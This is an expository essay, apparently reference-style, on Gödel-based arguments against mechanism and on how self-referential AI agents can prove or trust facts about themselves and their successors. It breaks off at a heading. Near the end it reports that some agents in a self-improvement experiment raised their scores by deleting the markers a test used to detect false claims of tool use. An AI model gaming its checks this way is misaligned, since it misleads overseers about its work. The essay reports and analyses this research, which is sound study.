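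For a human being, x would include everything that affected their thinking, down to random events in their brain. Penrose proposes to deal with chance by considering every possible robot. If the procedure tosses a coin three times, there are eight possible sequences of results, and a program can simulate them all. Rare mistakes can then be removed by having the robots vote on each statement. For example, if each of three robots is wrong about one statement in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong about three in ten thousand.

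Mistakes often aren't independent, though, since robots built by the same procedure may share a misleading intuition, and voting won't remove it. McDermott also objects that mathematicians learn from each other, and that one of them may have taken up the subject because of a beloved third-grade teacher, so the simulation must include the colleagues and the teacher too. He suspects we would end up simulating billions of copies of the universe. It would be hard to find the mathematicians in them, let alone show that together they formed a sound system.

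### A theorem about reliable reasoners

Still, McDermott finds a correct and "quite ingenious" theorem in this part of the book. Suppose a community of mathematicians answers questions about whether particular programs ever stop. It has 500 years to answer each question and another 500 to search for mistakes. Suppose also that, for questions up to a certain length, every answer that survives the search is correct.

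We can write a program that collects all these answers, derives their consequences, and stops only if it derives that it will never stop. If it did stop, correct answers would have led to a false conclusion, which is impossible. So it never stops, and the community never answers whether it does. The question fits within the community's length limit if we set that limit high enough, because raising it from a thousand characters to a million adds only three digits to the program.

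Anyone who knew that the community was reliable could follow this proof and answer the question. But the theorem would show that people can outdo a program only if they knew that a program for their whole community was reliable. McDermott points out that a disc containing a computerised version of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss would not be enough, because we would need the program for a community and its surroundings. He also doubts that anyone could prove that such a program would be reliable whatever random events occurred.

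Penrose thinks his argument holds even if the robots make mistakes. He considers a finite set of starred statements and says that only a "conspiracy" could prevent every computational procedure from removing all the false ones. No conspiracy is needed, because the robots' difficulty is knowing which program removes exactly the false statements. Such a program exists for any finite set, since it can simply contain a list of the right answers.

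In the book, Penrose illustrates the argument with a dialogue between a robot mathematician and its creator. The robot is certain that it and the other robots are infallible. It realises that the known procedures could not have given them this ability, decides that God must have put a divine algorithm into them through the random elements, and goes mad. McDermott suggests that the robot could have said that robots must very occasionally make mistakes, and that its claim to be infallible was one of them. Penrose replies that a robot that humble would have changed the flavour of the story, and that he deals with mistakes elsewhere in the book.

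### Unknowable, or not known to be sound?

In his reply in *Psyche*, Penrose counts Chalmers, Maudlin, McDermott and Moravec among the critics who escape Gödel's argument by supposing that our program is unknowable. This doesn't fit Chalmers or McDermott very well. Chalmers says that we couldn't discover our program by introspection, but he allows that we might learn it by studying our brains. He sees no contradiction in that, because we would be using evidence from outside the program. McDermott imagines that he already has the program's listing. Both instead deny that we would know the program to be sound.

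Penrose's *Foreword to A Computable Universe* (2012) still treats the objections in much the same way. He lists three main ones: people make errors, the program is too complicated for us to find its Gödel sentence, and we don't know the program. He leaves out the possibility Gödel raised, that we might have both the program and its Gödel sentence and be unable to prove the sentence true.

An unknowable program raises a separate problem for Penrose's argument, because people can't write down the program's Gödel sentence without knowing its index. *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*, another reply to *Shadows of the Mind*, points out that people may still know that some such computation never stops, without knowing which one. This weaker knowledge doesn't produce Penrose's contradiction.

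McCullough correctly argues that if human reasoning is a program, then either it is unsound, or we can't know both what it is and that it is sound. He describes an experiment to show that greater intelligence would not remove such limits. Probes in a person's brain light a lamp marked "yes" or "no" according to what the person believes. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' lamp light?" If the person believes it will, only the "yes" lamp lights, and if they believe it won't, the "no" lamp lights, so either belief is false. A person whose beliefs are all true must therefore have no opinion on the question, although an onlooker can easily see that neither lamp will light. Natural selection could make people more intelligent without changing this.

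Penrose's argument therefore depends most on the assumption that we know our own reasoning is sound. Chalmers came to think this assumption was the argument's deepest flaw. He derived a contradiction from it, together with Peano arithmetic and some ordinary principles about belief, without supposing that the believer is a machine.

Penrose answered with an imaginary believer that gives verdicts only on P-sentences and always gets them right. It can also think that all its verdicts are true. This causes no contradiction, because the thought is not a P-sentence and so never becomes a verdict. Penrose is right that trusting oneself need not be inconsistent, and Carlson later confirmed this for a machine that can discuss its own knowledge.

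But Penrose's believer is not a machine, since no program can decide every P-sentence. Suppose a machine knows its own index e, and its output includes PA and every logical consequence of that output. The sentence "every P-sentence that program e prints is true" is then a P-sentence too, because it means the error search for e never stops. It is also equivalent to Con(W_e), so a machine that printed it would also print its own consistency sentence and be inconsistent. Such a machine therefore can't know both its program and its soundness, even if soundness is limited to P-sentences.

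Natural selection gives us no reason to think that people know both which program they are running and that it is never wrong about numbers. Our ancestors could track deer and get on with their neighbours without knowing either.

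## Does "we are machines, but cannot know which" say anything?

Mechanists can answer Lucas and Penrose by saying that some program has exactly our mathematical output, although we can't prove of any particular program that it does. Lucas thought this answer was worthless. In *Satan stultified*, his reply to Benacerraf (first published in 1968; Lucas 2003), he compares the mechanist to a card player who guards their hand so closely that they never play a card.

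### Lucas's complaint

Lucas says he never meant to give a single proof that minds are not machines. His game against the mechanist is a method for refuting any particular version of mechanism, and he claims that it would defeat every possible machine, as long as the mechanist presents them one at a time.

The recipe can't start if the mechanist names no machine, and Lucas blames the mechanist for this. If he asks which machine he is and hears only that he is himself, he has learned nothing. He says that this answer would "evacuate the mechanist thesis of all content". We can set out the charge as an argument:

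1. "Some program has exactly my output" says something only if I could, at least in principle, find out which program it is.
2. According to Benacerraf's mechanist, I can't.
3. So "some program has exactly my output" says nothing.

The weak point is line 1. The mechanist is saying "I am a machine", which is a different claim from the empty "I am the machine that I am". Similarly, "the murderer is whoever killed the victim" is empty, but "the victim was murdered" rules out illness, accident and suicide, even if nobody ever finds the culprit.

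Lucas doesn't apply so strict a standard to his own ideas. In the same paper he says he can't give anyone a formula that covers all truths, but he doesn't conclude that "truth" is an empty word. He says he thinks he knows what truth is and can recognise particular truths.

### Existence without an instance

Mathematicians often prove that something exists without finding it. For example, at least one digit must occur infinitely often in the decimal expansion of π, because the expansion never ends and there are only ten digits. Nobody has yet proved that any particular digit occurs infinitely often.

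Lucas could reply that someone may identify such a digit one day, while Benacerraf's mechanist can never identify the program. But an instance can also be impossible to identify in principle. Let c be 0 if PA is consistent and 1 if it isn't. A mathematician limited to PA can prove that c exists, because PA is either consistent or not, and c has a value in both cases. They can't prove that c is 0, since that would give them a proof of Con(PA), and they can't prove that c is 1, since that is false. They still know something about c, such as that it isn't 2. Carlson's machine similarly knows that some program has its output but can't know which.

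### A refutation for every machine?

Lucas also accuses the mechanist of ω-inconsistency. A system is ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a certain property, but also proves for each particular number (0, 1, 2 and so on) that it doesn't. This is much like insisting that a prize is in one of the boxes after opening every box and finding it empty. According to Lucas, the mechanist says that some program represents him, although for each program there is an argument that it does not.

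Benacerraf's argument shows only that Lucas can't prove that any particular program is his. That is different from proving, for each program, that it isn't his. In the example of c, the mathematician can't prove that c is 0 and can't prove that c is 1, but they haven't ruled out both values.

Lucas thinks he can close this gap by checking any program the mechanist names. He would check whether it contains basic arithmetic and whether he can prove everything it prints. The first check is easy, but if the program really is his own, Benacerraf's argument implies that he can't complete the second.

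The recipe also makes Lucas inconsistent if he applies it to every program. Stanisław Krajewski's essay in Studia Semiotyczne's *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020) presents a general theorem that this happens to anyone who uses such a recipe systematically. Suppose Lucas has a mechanical rule that gives a sentence F(n) for each program n, and that program n never prints F(n) if its output is consistent with basic arithmetic. Gödel's construction provides such a rule.

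We can write a program that computes and prints F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. Let k be its index. Program k prints F(k), so its output can't be consistent with basic arithmetic. That output is the list of Lucas's replies, so his replies contradict each other or basic arithmetic.

Lucas could avoid this by replying only to consistent machines. But as Koellner observed, assuming that Lucas can always recognise them already assumes that he isn't a machine. Lucas suggests asking the mechanist whether a machine is consistent instead.

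### Asking the Devil

Lucas imagines the mechanist as Satan, who claims to know a certain machine well enough to say that it is equivalent to Lucas. Lucas asks him whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If Satan says yes, the machine is inconsistent, so it isn't Lucas. If he says no, the machine is consistent, because an inconsistent machine would prove everything, and so its Gödel sentence is true. Lucas can now produce that sentence as true and the machine can't, so again the machine isn't Lucas.

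The second half of this argument compares Lucas after he has heard Satan's answer with a machine that hasn't heard it. The machine could draw the same conclusion if Satan told it the same thing. Lucas says that he deliberately speaks of "producing" a sentence as true rather than proving it in some absolute sense. But if he may produce sentences on Satan's authority, we should allow the machine to do so too.

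A more modest mechanist might conjecture, based on evidence about Lucas's brain, that he is a particular machine, and admit not knowing whether the machine proves its Gödel sentence. Lucas says this ignorance would make the claim look suspect. But scientists often propose a theory before they can answer every mathematical question about it.

A mechanist who makes this conjecture is committed to the machine's consistency, assuming that Lucas is consistent. Wright suggests that people who think Gödel's argument demonstrates the Gödel sentence are mistaking the discovery of a commitment for the discovery of a truth. He compares this to our belief in the material world. Everything we ordinarily do commits us to its existence, but pointing this out doesn't refute a sceptic. Likewise, the mechanist's commitment doesn't give Lucas a proof that the machine is consistent.

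Lucas also objects that mechanism can worry us only if someone could, in principle, know our program and predict everything we do. But Benacerraf's result limits what Lucas, or anyone with the same mathematical output, can prove. Someone with stronger axioms might still know Lucas's program, prove that it is sound, and predict which theorems he can prove. So if mechanism is worrying because it makes us predictable, Lucas still has reason to worry.

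Gaifman (2000), in *What Godel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, compares this situation to Spinoza's view of freedom. Spinoza thought people's actions are predetermined and that people feel free because they don't understand their own nature. A person can recognise this as a general truth, as Spinoza believed he had, without knowing in detail how their actions are predetermined.

### What the claim rules out

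Mechanism has content because it could be false. We can number all the programs, but Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets shows that there are too many sets of sentences to number. Most sets of sentences therefore have no program that lists them. Mechanism is the claim that K, the set of sentences we can prove, does have one.

If K has a program, then by Gödel's disjunction there are also mathematical truths that no human could ever prove, a consequence many mathematicians would dislike. In 1930 David Hilbert declared that mathematicians "must know" and "will know", meaning that they can solve every mathematical problem, and a proof that he was right would refute mechanism.

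### When "there is" means "we can find"

Some mathematicians accept something like Lucas's first premise, at least within mathematics. Constructivists hold that a proof that something exists must supply an example or a method of finding one. They reject the proof about π because it shows only that the ten digits can't all occur finitely often. The best-known constructivists, the intuitionists, also have their own account of "not", in which proving "not A" means showing that any proof of A would lead to a contradiction.

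Suppose an intuitionist treats "some program has exactly my output" as a mathematical statement. To prove it, they would have to supply a program and a proof that it has their output. They would then know "I am this machine", and Reinhardt derived a contradiction from that knowledge using only steps that intuitionists accept. So any proof of the statement leads to a contradiction, which for the intuitionist is a proof that they are not a machine.

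The intuitionist's conclusion is weaker than Lucas's, although the two sound alike. The intuitionist has shown only that they can never prove, in the intuitionist sense, that some program has their output. A mechanist who uses classical logic can accept this and still believe that such a program exists. The mechanist can also reply that whether a brain carries out some program is a question about the physical world, to which constructivists may well not apply their standard of proof.

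Constructivists reach a similar conclusion about unprovable truths. Studia Semiotyczne's collection discusses Per Martin-Löf's proof that constructive mathematics has no absolute unknowables. To establish that a statement is unknowable, one would have to show that nobody could prove either it or its negation. But for a constructivist, showing that the statement cannot be proved is itself a proof of its negation.

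Wright uses the intuitionist account of "not" to argue for a Gödel sentence without first assuming that the system is consistent. Suppose an intuitionist accepts every method of proof in a system S, and some number k codes a proof in S of the system's Gödel sentence. The intuitionist would then accept the Gödel sentence, which means that no number codes a proof of it in S. This contradicts the supposition about k, so k doesn't code such a proof. The same reasoning applies to every other number, which establishes the Gödel sentence.

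This is a clever answer to Putnam's objection that Lucas needs to know the system is consistent. But the intuitionist must still recognise that every proof in S is acceptable. This requirement is much the same as Benacerraf's condition 9b, which the mechanist says we can't establish for our own program.

### What would be left for psychology?

One of Benacerraf's acquaintances concluded from his argument that psychology as we know it is impossible. Gaifman's milder conclusion is that we can speculate about how we reason and confirm some general aspects of our speculations, but we can't have a full, detailed theory. He compares this to the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that psychology must always remain imprecise. Gaifman thinks both limits arise because the person constructing the theory is also its subject.

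Gaifman overstates the limit when he says we could never know how our program works. His argument shows that we couldn't recognise, on mathematical grounds, that a program represents all our mathematical reasoning. As Gödel pointed out, we might still understand the physical mechanism completely.

The psychologist and the subject are usually different people, too. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described faulty procedures that explain many of the wrong answers schoolchildren give in subtraction. For example, a child who takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column gets 36 for 62 − 38, because 8 − 2 is 6 and 6 − 3 is 3. Brown and Burton could understand the procedure completely and see that it was wrong because they knew more arithmetic than the child.

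Their model would have been worse if it had always given the right answer, because they wanted to predict what children actually write. Psychologists who study mistakes don't need to prove that anyone's program is sound, so Gödel's obstacle doesn't affect them.

Linguists also look for programs. *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments* (Kashtan, 2020) describes how linguists who follow Noam Chomsky assume that people have a language faculty that generates the grammatical sentences of their language, and try to find its program from a finite collection of examples. If speakers accept "John is very tall" and "John is very, very tall", the linguist may conclude that the sentence is grammatical with any number of "very"s. Limits on memory and patience keep anyone from saying it with a million. The linguist also leaves out sentences that speakers garbled because someone interrupted them.

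Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a speaker knowing that a particular program prints exactly the sentences they find grammatical. They couldn't infer from this that the sentences are true, or even consistent with each other, because false and contradictory sentences can be grammatical. A contradiction arises only for a program that lists what someone can prove, including enough arithmetic.

Extending a finite record to an infinite set takes judgement. Kashtan imagines an experiment in which people have to produce a sentence with a given number of words. The experimenter records the lengths they manage, then extends this finite record to an infinite set of numbers that no program can list. Because the experimenter chose the set, it would be absurd to conclude that the people have an ability no program could match. Kashtan requires the extension to continue a trend in what people actually do.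 Researchers would face the same problem if they tried to work out from a mathematician's record whether K has a program.

Kashtan also has a better version of Lucas's complaint. He distinguishes mechanism as a research programme, in which scientists look for mechanical explanations, from mechanism as a claim about what the mind is. He calls the claim vacuous if people accept it on general principle, without a theory of the mind or a machine that simulates the mind. Accepted that way, it resembles the doctor's explanation in Molière's play, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

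This objection concerns explanation, not meaning. "Some program produces your mathematics" may be true, but it doesn't explain why you proved one theorem and missed another. Partial theories can begin to explain this, and they can support the general claim even if they turn out to be wrong. Descartes believed that animals are machines and explained the heartbeat by a kind of boiling of the blood. He was wrong, because the heart is a muscle that contracts, but his theory showed what a mechanical explanation of a living body could look like.

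Kashtan leaves open whether today's computational theories support mechanism about the mind in the same way. Linguists mostly describe the language program without saying how the brain runs it, which they expect neuroscience to explain later. Their theories therefore support the claim that the mind is a physical machine less directly than Descartes's theory of the heart supported his claim that animals are machines.

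## What can a program prove about itself when it has its own source code?

Unlike a person, who would have to find out which program they are running, a computer program can contain a copy of its own code or reconstruct it by Kleene's recursion theorem. Such a program is in much the same position as Alexander's machine, which knows its exact program but not that it is truthful. Researchers have studied this position by designing AI agents on paper that act only on what they can prove. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the general difficulty that any agent inside the world it is modelling has to reason about itself as a physical part of that world.

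### Facts within reach

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes one such design. The machine has axioms about its hardware, the initial contents of its memory, and how each instruction changes that memory. One axiom might state that bits 7 to 9 were 010 at the start. From these axioms and its inputs, the machine can work out what it will do in any given number of steps. It can store the axioms in the same memory they describe, for the same reason that a program can print its own source code.

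The machine can also observe itself with a special instruction that reads part of its memory and adds a theorem stating what was there at a particular time. Schmidhuber accepts the theorem without further proof because the computation has already shown it to be true. But reading takes time and can change what is being read. In his example, the machine starts reading at step 7,770,000 and gets its result at step 7,775,555, by which time a pointer to the current instruction would have changed many times. The instruction therefore doesn't cover memory that might change during the reading, although the machine can sometimes deduce those contents from its code.

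A program can prove general facts about itself too. If its instructions only ever add 2 to an even number, it can prove that it will never print an odd one. It can also prove that it will cooperate with a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a program called FairBot, which reads the other player's code and searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other player will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

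FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit on proof length is large enough, even though each copy must first find a proof that the other cooperates. PA can prove that if there is a short enough proof that FairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, PA then proves that FairBot cooperates, and this proof is short enough for both copies to find.

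### Forecasting one's own choice

Other programs can't predict themselves. Suppose a program F reads any program's code and always answers 0 or 1 as its prediction of what that program will print. As in the proof of Rice's theorem, we can write a program C that runs F on C's own code and then prints the opposite of F's answer. F is therefore wrong about C, no matter how F works. If F made its predictions by simulating programs, it would have to simulate C running F, which would be simulating C, and so on, so it would never answer.

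An agent that reasons by proof has the same problem. Suppose C instead searches the first million proofs in PA for one that shows what C will print. If it finds one, it prints the opposite, and if it doesn't, it prints 0. Finding such a proof would show that PA is inconsistent, because tracing C's steps would give another proof in PA that C prints the opposite. So if PA is consistent, C finds nothing and prints 0.

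PA can prove this by tracing the whole run, but the proof isn't among the first million. An onlooker who trusts PA can skip the search and predict the result with the short argument just given. C can't use that argument within PA, because it assumes PA is consistent.

Most programs don't defy predictions, so an agent might try to avoid the problem by doing whatever it is shown a proof that it will do. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an adversary can exploit this policy. Suppose an adversary wants the agent to give away its money, and searches for a proof that it will. If a proof exists, the adversary finds it and shows it to the agent, and the agent gives the money away. The agent's logic can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent gives the money away, and the adversary will find that proof.

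An agent willing to defy such proofs has trouble with a puzzle called the troll bridge. A troll will blow up a bridge only if the agent crosses it as a result of inconsistent reasoning. Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing leads to an explosion. If the agent crosses anyway, its reasoning must be inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the logic therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and the agent stays away even if its reasoning is consistent and the bridge is safe.

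### Approving a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that build their own replacements in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). "Tiling" refers to a design that repeats from one agent to the next, like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam. It opens or closes a gate only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe, meaning that the water will stay below the top of the wall. The agent considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same system T. Since handing over is also an action, the agent, which we can call the builder, must first prove that it is safe:

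1. By reading the successor's code, the builder proves that the successor acts only when T proves that the action is safe.
2. The builder needs to conclude that all the successor's actions will be safe.
3. To do so, it needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe", for actions it hasn't yet considered.

The builder reasons in T. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that "if T proves this action is safe, then it is safe" only if T also proves that the action is safe. If T proved this principle for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including opening all the gates during a flood. The builder therefore can't approve the successor this way, even though it uses the same rule itself and the rule may never fail. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

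The builder could avoid the obstacle by working out each of the successor's decisions in advance and proving that each is safe, but then it would hardly need a successor. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, is about agents that must reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of themselves. A builder can't expect to predict every decision of such a successor, so it needs a general reason to trust the successor's reasoning.

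The obstacle arises even when the agent builds nothing new. If it is deciding whether to leave itself switched on overnight, its successor is the same agent the next day. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that an agent considering a change to its code can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound.

### A chain of weaker successors

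The builder can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be PA, and let each later system (T₁, T₂ and so on) add the principle that whatever the previous system proves is true. An agent that uses T₃ can trust whatever T₂ proves, so it can approve a successor that uses T₂. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The last agent has only PA and can't approve another agent like itself.

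If an agent starts with T₃₆₅ and replaces itself once a day, it will have only PA after a year. Each replacement may be faster and have better sensors, but it must use a weaker theory. This loss may not matter for running a dam, since PA is enough for a great deal of mathematics. The limit on the number of replacements is the serious problem.

Starting with a stronger system doesn't make the chain endless. An agent could start with the combined axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, then choose a successor that uses T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ or any other Tₙ, but the countdown would start from that number. We can continue the sequence of systems through the infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends.

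Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which, according to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. But Alexander showed that truthful machines can't trust one another in an infinite chain if they know one another's programs and basic facts about computable ordinals. Truthful agents in an infinite chain must therefore know less or trust one another in a more limited way.

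*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the successor think but not act. The successor could find proofs and hand them to the builder, which would check them and operate the gates. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the builder would still benefit from the successor's intelligence. Similarly, an agent that modifies itself could be allowed to improve the code that searches for proofs, but not to rewrite the code that checks them and acts.

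*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents logics whose axioms for belief and knowledge are too weak to prove Löb's theorem. They describe agents that know only truths and believe no contradictions, but don't always know whether they know something. This is a reasonable model of people, who form beliefs from incomplete evidence. It helps the builder less, because the builder acts on whatever T proves, and T meets the conditions for Löb's theorem whatever logic we use to describe the builder's beliefs.

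### Rewriting on proof of benefit

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and a utility function that measures its expected performance over the rest of its lifetime. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher utility than continuing with the old one. When it finds both, the machine switches.

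Continuing with the current program includes searching for even better ones. If waiting to find one had a higher expected value than switching now, the machine could not correctly prove that it should switch now. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch is globally optimal, meaning that the machine never accepts a small improvement that would make it miss a larger one.

He assumes only that the machine's axioms are consistent, which isn't always enough, because its axioms about the environment can be consistent but false. Suppose one axiom is that pressing a certain lever always brings a reward. The machine might then prove that it should rewrite itself to press the lever forever, and make the change even if the lever has stopped working. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar objection to all agents that rely on proof. Such agents must start from assumed probabilities to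 prove anything about their environment, so their conclusions are no more reliable than statistical estimates based on the same assumptions.

The Löbian obstacle also limits which rewrites the machine can approve. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. This is plausible if the saved time goes directly to the machine's task. But if the only benefit is making later rewrites sooner, the machine must also show that those rewrites will be good. In general, it can show only that it will have proved them good. This limit doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which applies only to switches the machine has justified, but it may leave the machine with few switches to make.

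Schmidhuber acknowledges that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. He adds that people can't do much in such cases either. But people often improve software by testing a change, without proving that it is good.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) asks for a more modest kind of proof. In her design, anyone, including a language model, may propose a change to a running system, but the change must come with evidence. A small, trusted program called a gate checks the evidence and admits or rejects the change. Only the gate has to be reliable, so it doesn't matter how the proposer found the proof.

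Amin's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rules can be changed while it is running. Normally, a number can't be used as an operation. One proposed change lets a number mean "multiply by this number", so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The change comes with a proof, checked by Lean, that everything that worked before still gives the same result, so the gate admits it. Another proposed change would double every numerical result. No such proof exists for this change, because 1 + 2 would give 6 instead of 3, so the gate rejects it.

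The gate's rules can change too, but only through another gate one level up, whose rules can change only through the gate above it. The system therefore always relies on something it hasn't checked from within. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection as an open question. Her gate shows that a change preserves what the interpreter already did, but not that the change is a good idea, so it guarantees much less than the dam's builder needs.

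### Trusting one's future self by degrees

The Löbian obstacle concerns proof, so an agent might avoid it by assigning probabilities instead. Paul Christiano and three colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, took this approach in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They wanted a reasoner that knows its own probabilities. If P(φ) is the probability it gives to a sentence φ, then for any fractions a and b:

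if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

If the reasoner's probability for φ lies strictly between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, it is certain that it does.

This principle avoids contradiction even when a sentence refers to its own probability. Let L be the sentence "I give L a probability below 0.5". If the reasoner gave L a probability of 0.4, it would be certain that the probability was below 0.5, and so certain of L. If it gave L 0.6, it would be certain that L was false. So it must give L exactly 0.5. It is then certain that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but uncertain whether it is below 0.5. Christiano and his colleagues proved that probabilities for all sentences can satisfy this principle together with the usual laws of probability.

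No program can compute these probabilities, though. The reasoner gives every theorem of arithmetic a probability of 1 and every refutable sentence a probability of 0, and no program can always tell theorems from refutable sentences.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces a method that a program can use to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and revise them each day as a slow theorem prover produces new theorems. We can think of each probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The program is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

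Many kinds of good reasoning follow from this condition. Suppose there is no quick way to predict distant digits of π. If the inductor kept giving "this digit is a 7" a probability of 30%, a trader could profit by selling shares in such sentences, because only about one digit in ten is a 7. The inductor therefore learns to give these sentences a probability of about 10%.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its future self. Roughly, if it supposes that its later probability for a sentence will be above 90%, it gives the sentence at least about 90% now. The dam's builder wanted something similar from T, but could get it only for actions that T already proved safe.

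If the inductor knew its future probabilities exactly, the paradoxes would return. Consider the sentence "Tomorrow I will give this sentence less than 50%." If the inductor supposed that tomorrow's probability would be 50% or more, it would have to conclude that the sentence was false, and so couldn't defer to its future self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the method, explains that the theorem about self-trust gives the inductor only limited-precision access to its later beliefs, so it can't tell exactly whether a probability near 50% will fall above or below that value.

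A logical inductor's confidence in its own logic is also limited. An inductor that uses PA becomes increasingly confident that PA has no contradiction with a proof of up to a million symbols on day 1, two million on day 2, and so on, even if the limit grows much faster than this. But its probability for Con(PA), which concerns proofs of every length, never approaches 100%, because PA doesn't prove Con(PA) and a logical inductor doesn't become certain of anything its theorem prover can't establish.

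Garrabrant and colleagues call their method theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, it doesn't select which questions to work on, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. An agent deciding today whether to replace itself can't tell from the theorem whether its trust is already accurate enough.

Small errors can also add up over many replacements. If each of a thousand successors independently has a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is only about 37%. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated technical note, finds that any error in an agent's knowledge of its future self's choices carries over, without growing, into its assessment of a modification. The agent can become stable only if this error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. The note doesn't show that this will happen.

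### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement of proof and tested each modification instead. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent looks at where it failed on a set of programming tasks, proposes an improvement, and edits its own program to implement it. The system tests the new agent and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. It then chooses an archived agent to modify, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.

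The language model stays fixed, so the system rewrites only the code around it. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the system solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

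Zhang and colleagues compared this with two simpler versions. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed. When each modification had to start from the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvements harder. On SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents. A Gödel machine would have rejected both unless it could prove that they would lead to better agents later.

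Tests can mislead because choosing the highest scorer from many agents favours lucky ones. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the tasks used during the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. But luck doesn't explain all of the improvement. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, even though it had not encountered Polyglot during the search.

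A test score is also weak evidence about an agent's descendants. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at programming will be better at improving itself, since improving itself is a programming task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that better programmers aren't always better at improving themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that they guide their search by a measure of an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This is another form of the problem the dam's builder faced. To judge a successor that will make successors of its own, we need to know more than how it does on today's tasks.

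The Darwin Gödel Machine can't rewrite the process that tests agents, maintains the archive and chooses which agent to modify. Zhang and colleagues leave that for future work. Even a fixed process can fail if an agent can interfere with what it measures. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the research, reported a side experiment in using the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. Some agents got high scores by removing the markers the test used to detect these claims.

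## Do these limits bind AI systems that can read their own weights?

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a program, and it could in principle open the file that contains it. The theorems don't stop it from finding out which file that is. They apply to reasoners that prove only truths and accept everything that follows from what they have proved, and no language model is like that. Language models often describe themselves poorly, but for reasons unrelated to these theorems.

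### What counts as the model's program

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. For each step, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model's architecture specifies how this calculation combines the text with billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model on examples.

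What a model writes depends on more than its weights and architecture. The inference code runs the calculation and picks each token, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours likely tokens. The output also depends on the context (the developer's instructions, the user's messages and any documents) and on what any tools, such as a search engine, return. Even at temperature 0, when the code always picks the most likely token, the same prompt can produce different text. This is because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can change slightly if a busy server adds them in a different order.

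"The model's program" can mean the weights file or the whole system, which also includes the code, settings, instructions and tools. Only the whole system could have a definite output like W_e, and only once we decide how to treat randomness and the user's messages.

### Identifying the file

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. With a good method, changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. Suppose a model can run commands on the computer that hosts it. If it calculates the hash of the weights file there and finds the same hash listed for that computer in the developer's deployment record, it has excellent evidence about which weights it runs on.

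The model has learned this as an engineer would, from third-person evidence. No theorem rules out such knowledge, but the model could be wrong if someone had tampered with the record, or if its commands ran on a different computer from the one that hosts it, as they often do.

Behaviour can identify a model too. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method based on one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color" and "Name a fruit". Models often give the same answers, but each has unusual ones that it tends to repeat. Forty answers identified the right model among 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. Of 96 online services tested, 92 matched the model they advertised. A model with internet access could ask its own service the same questions.

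### Checking the theorems' conditions

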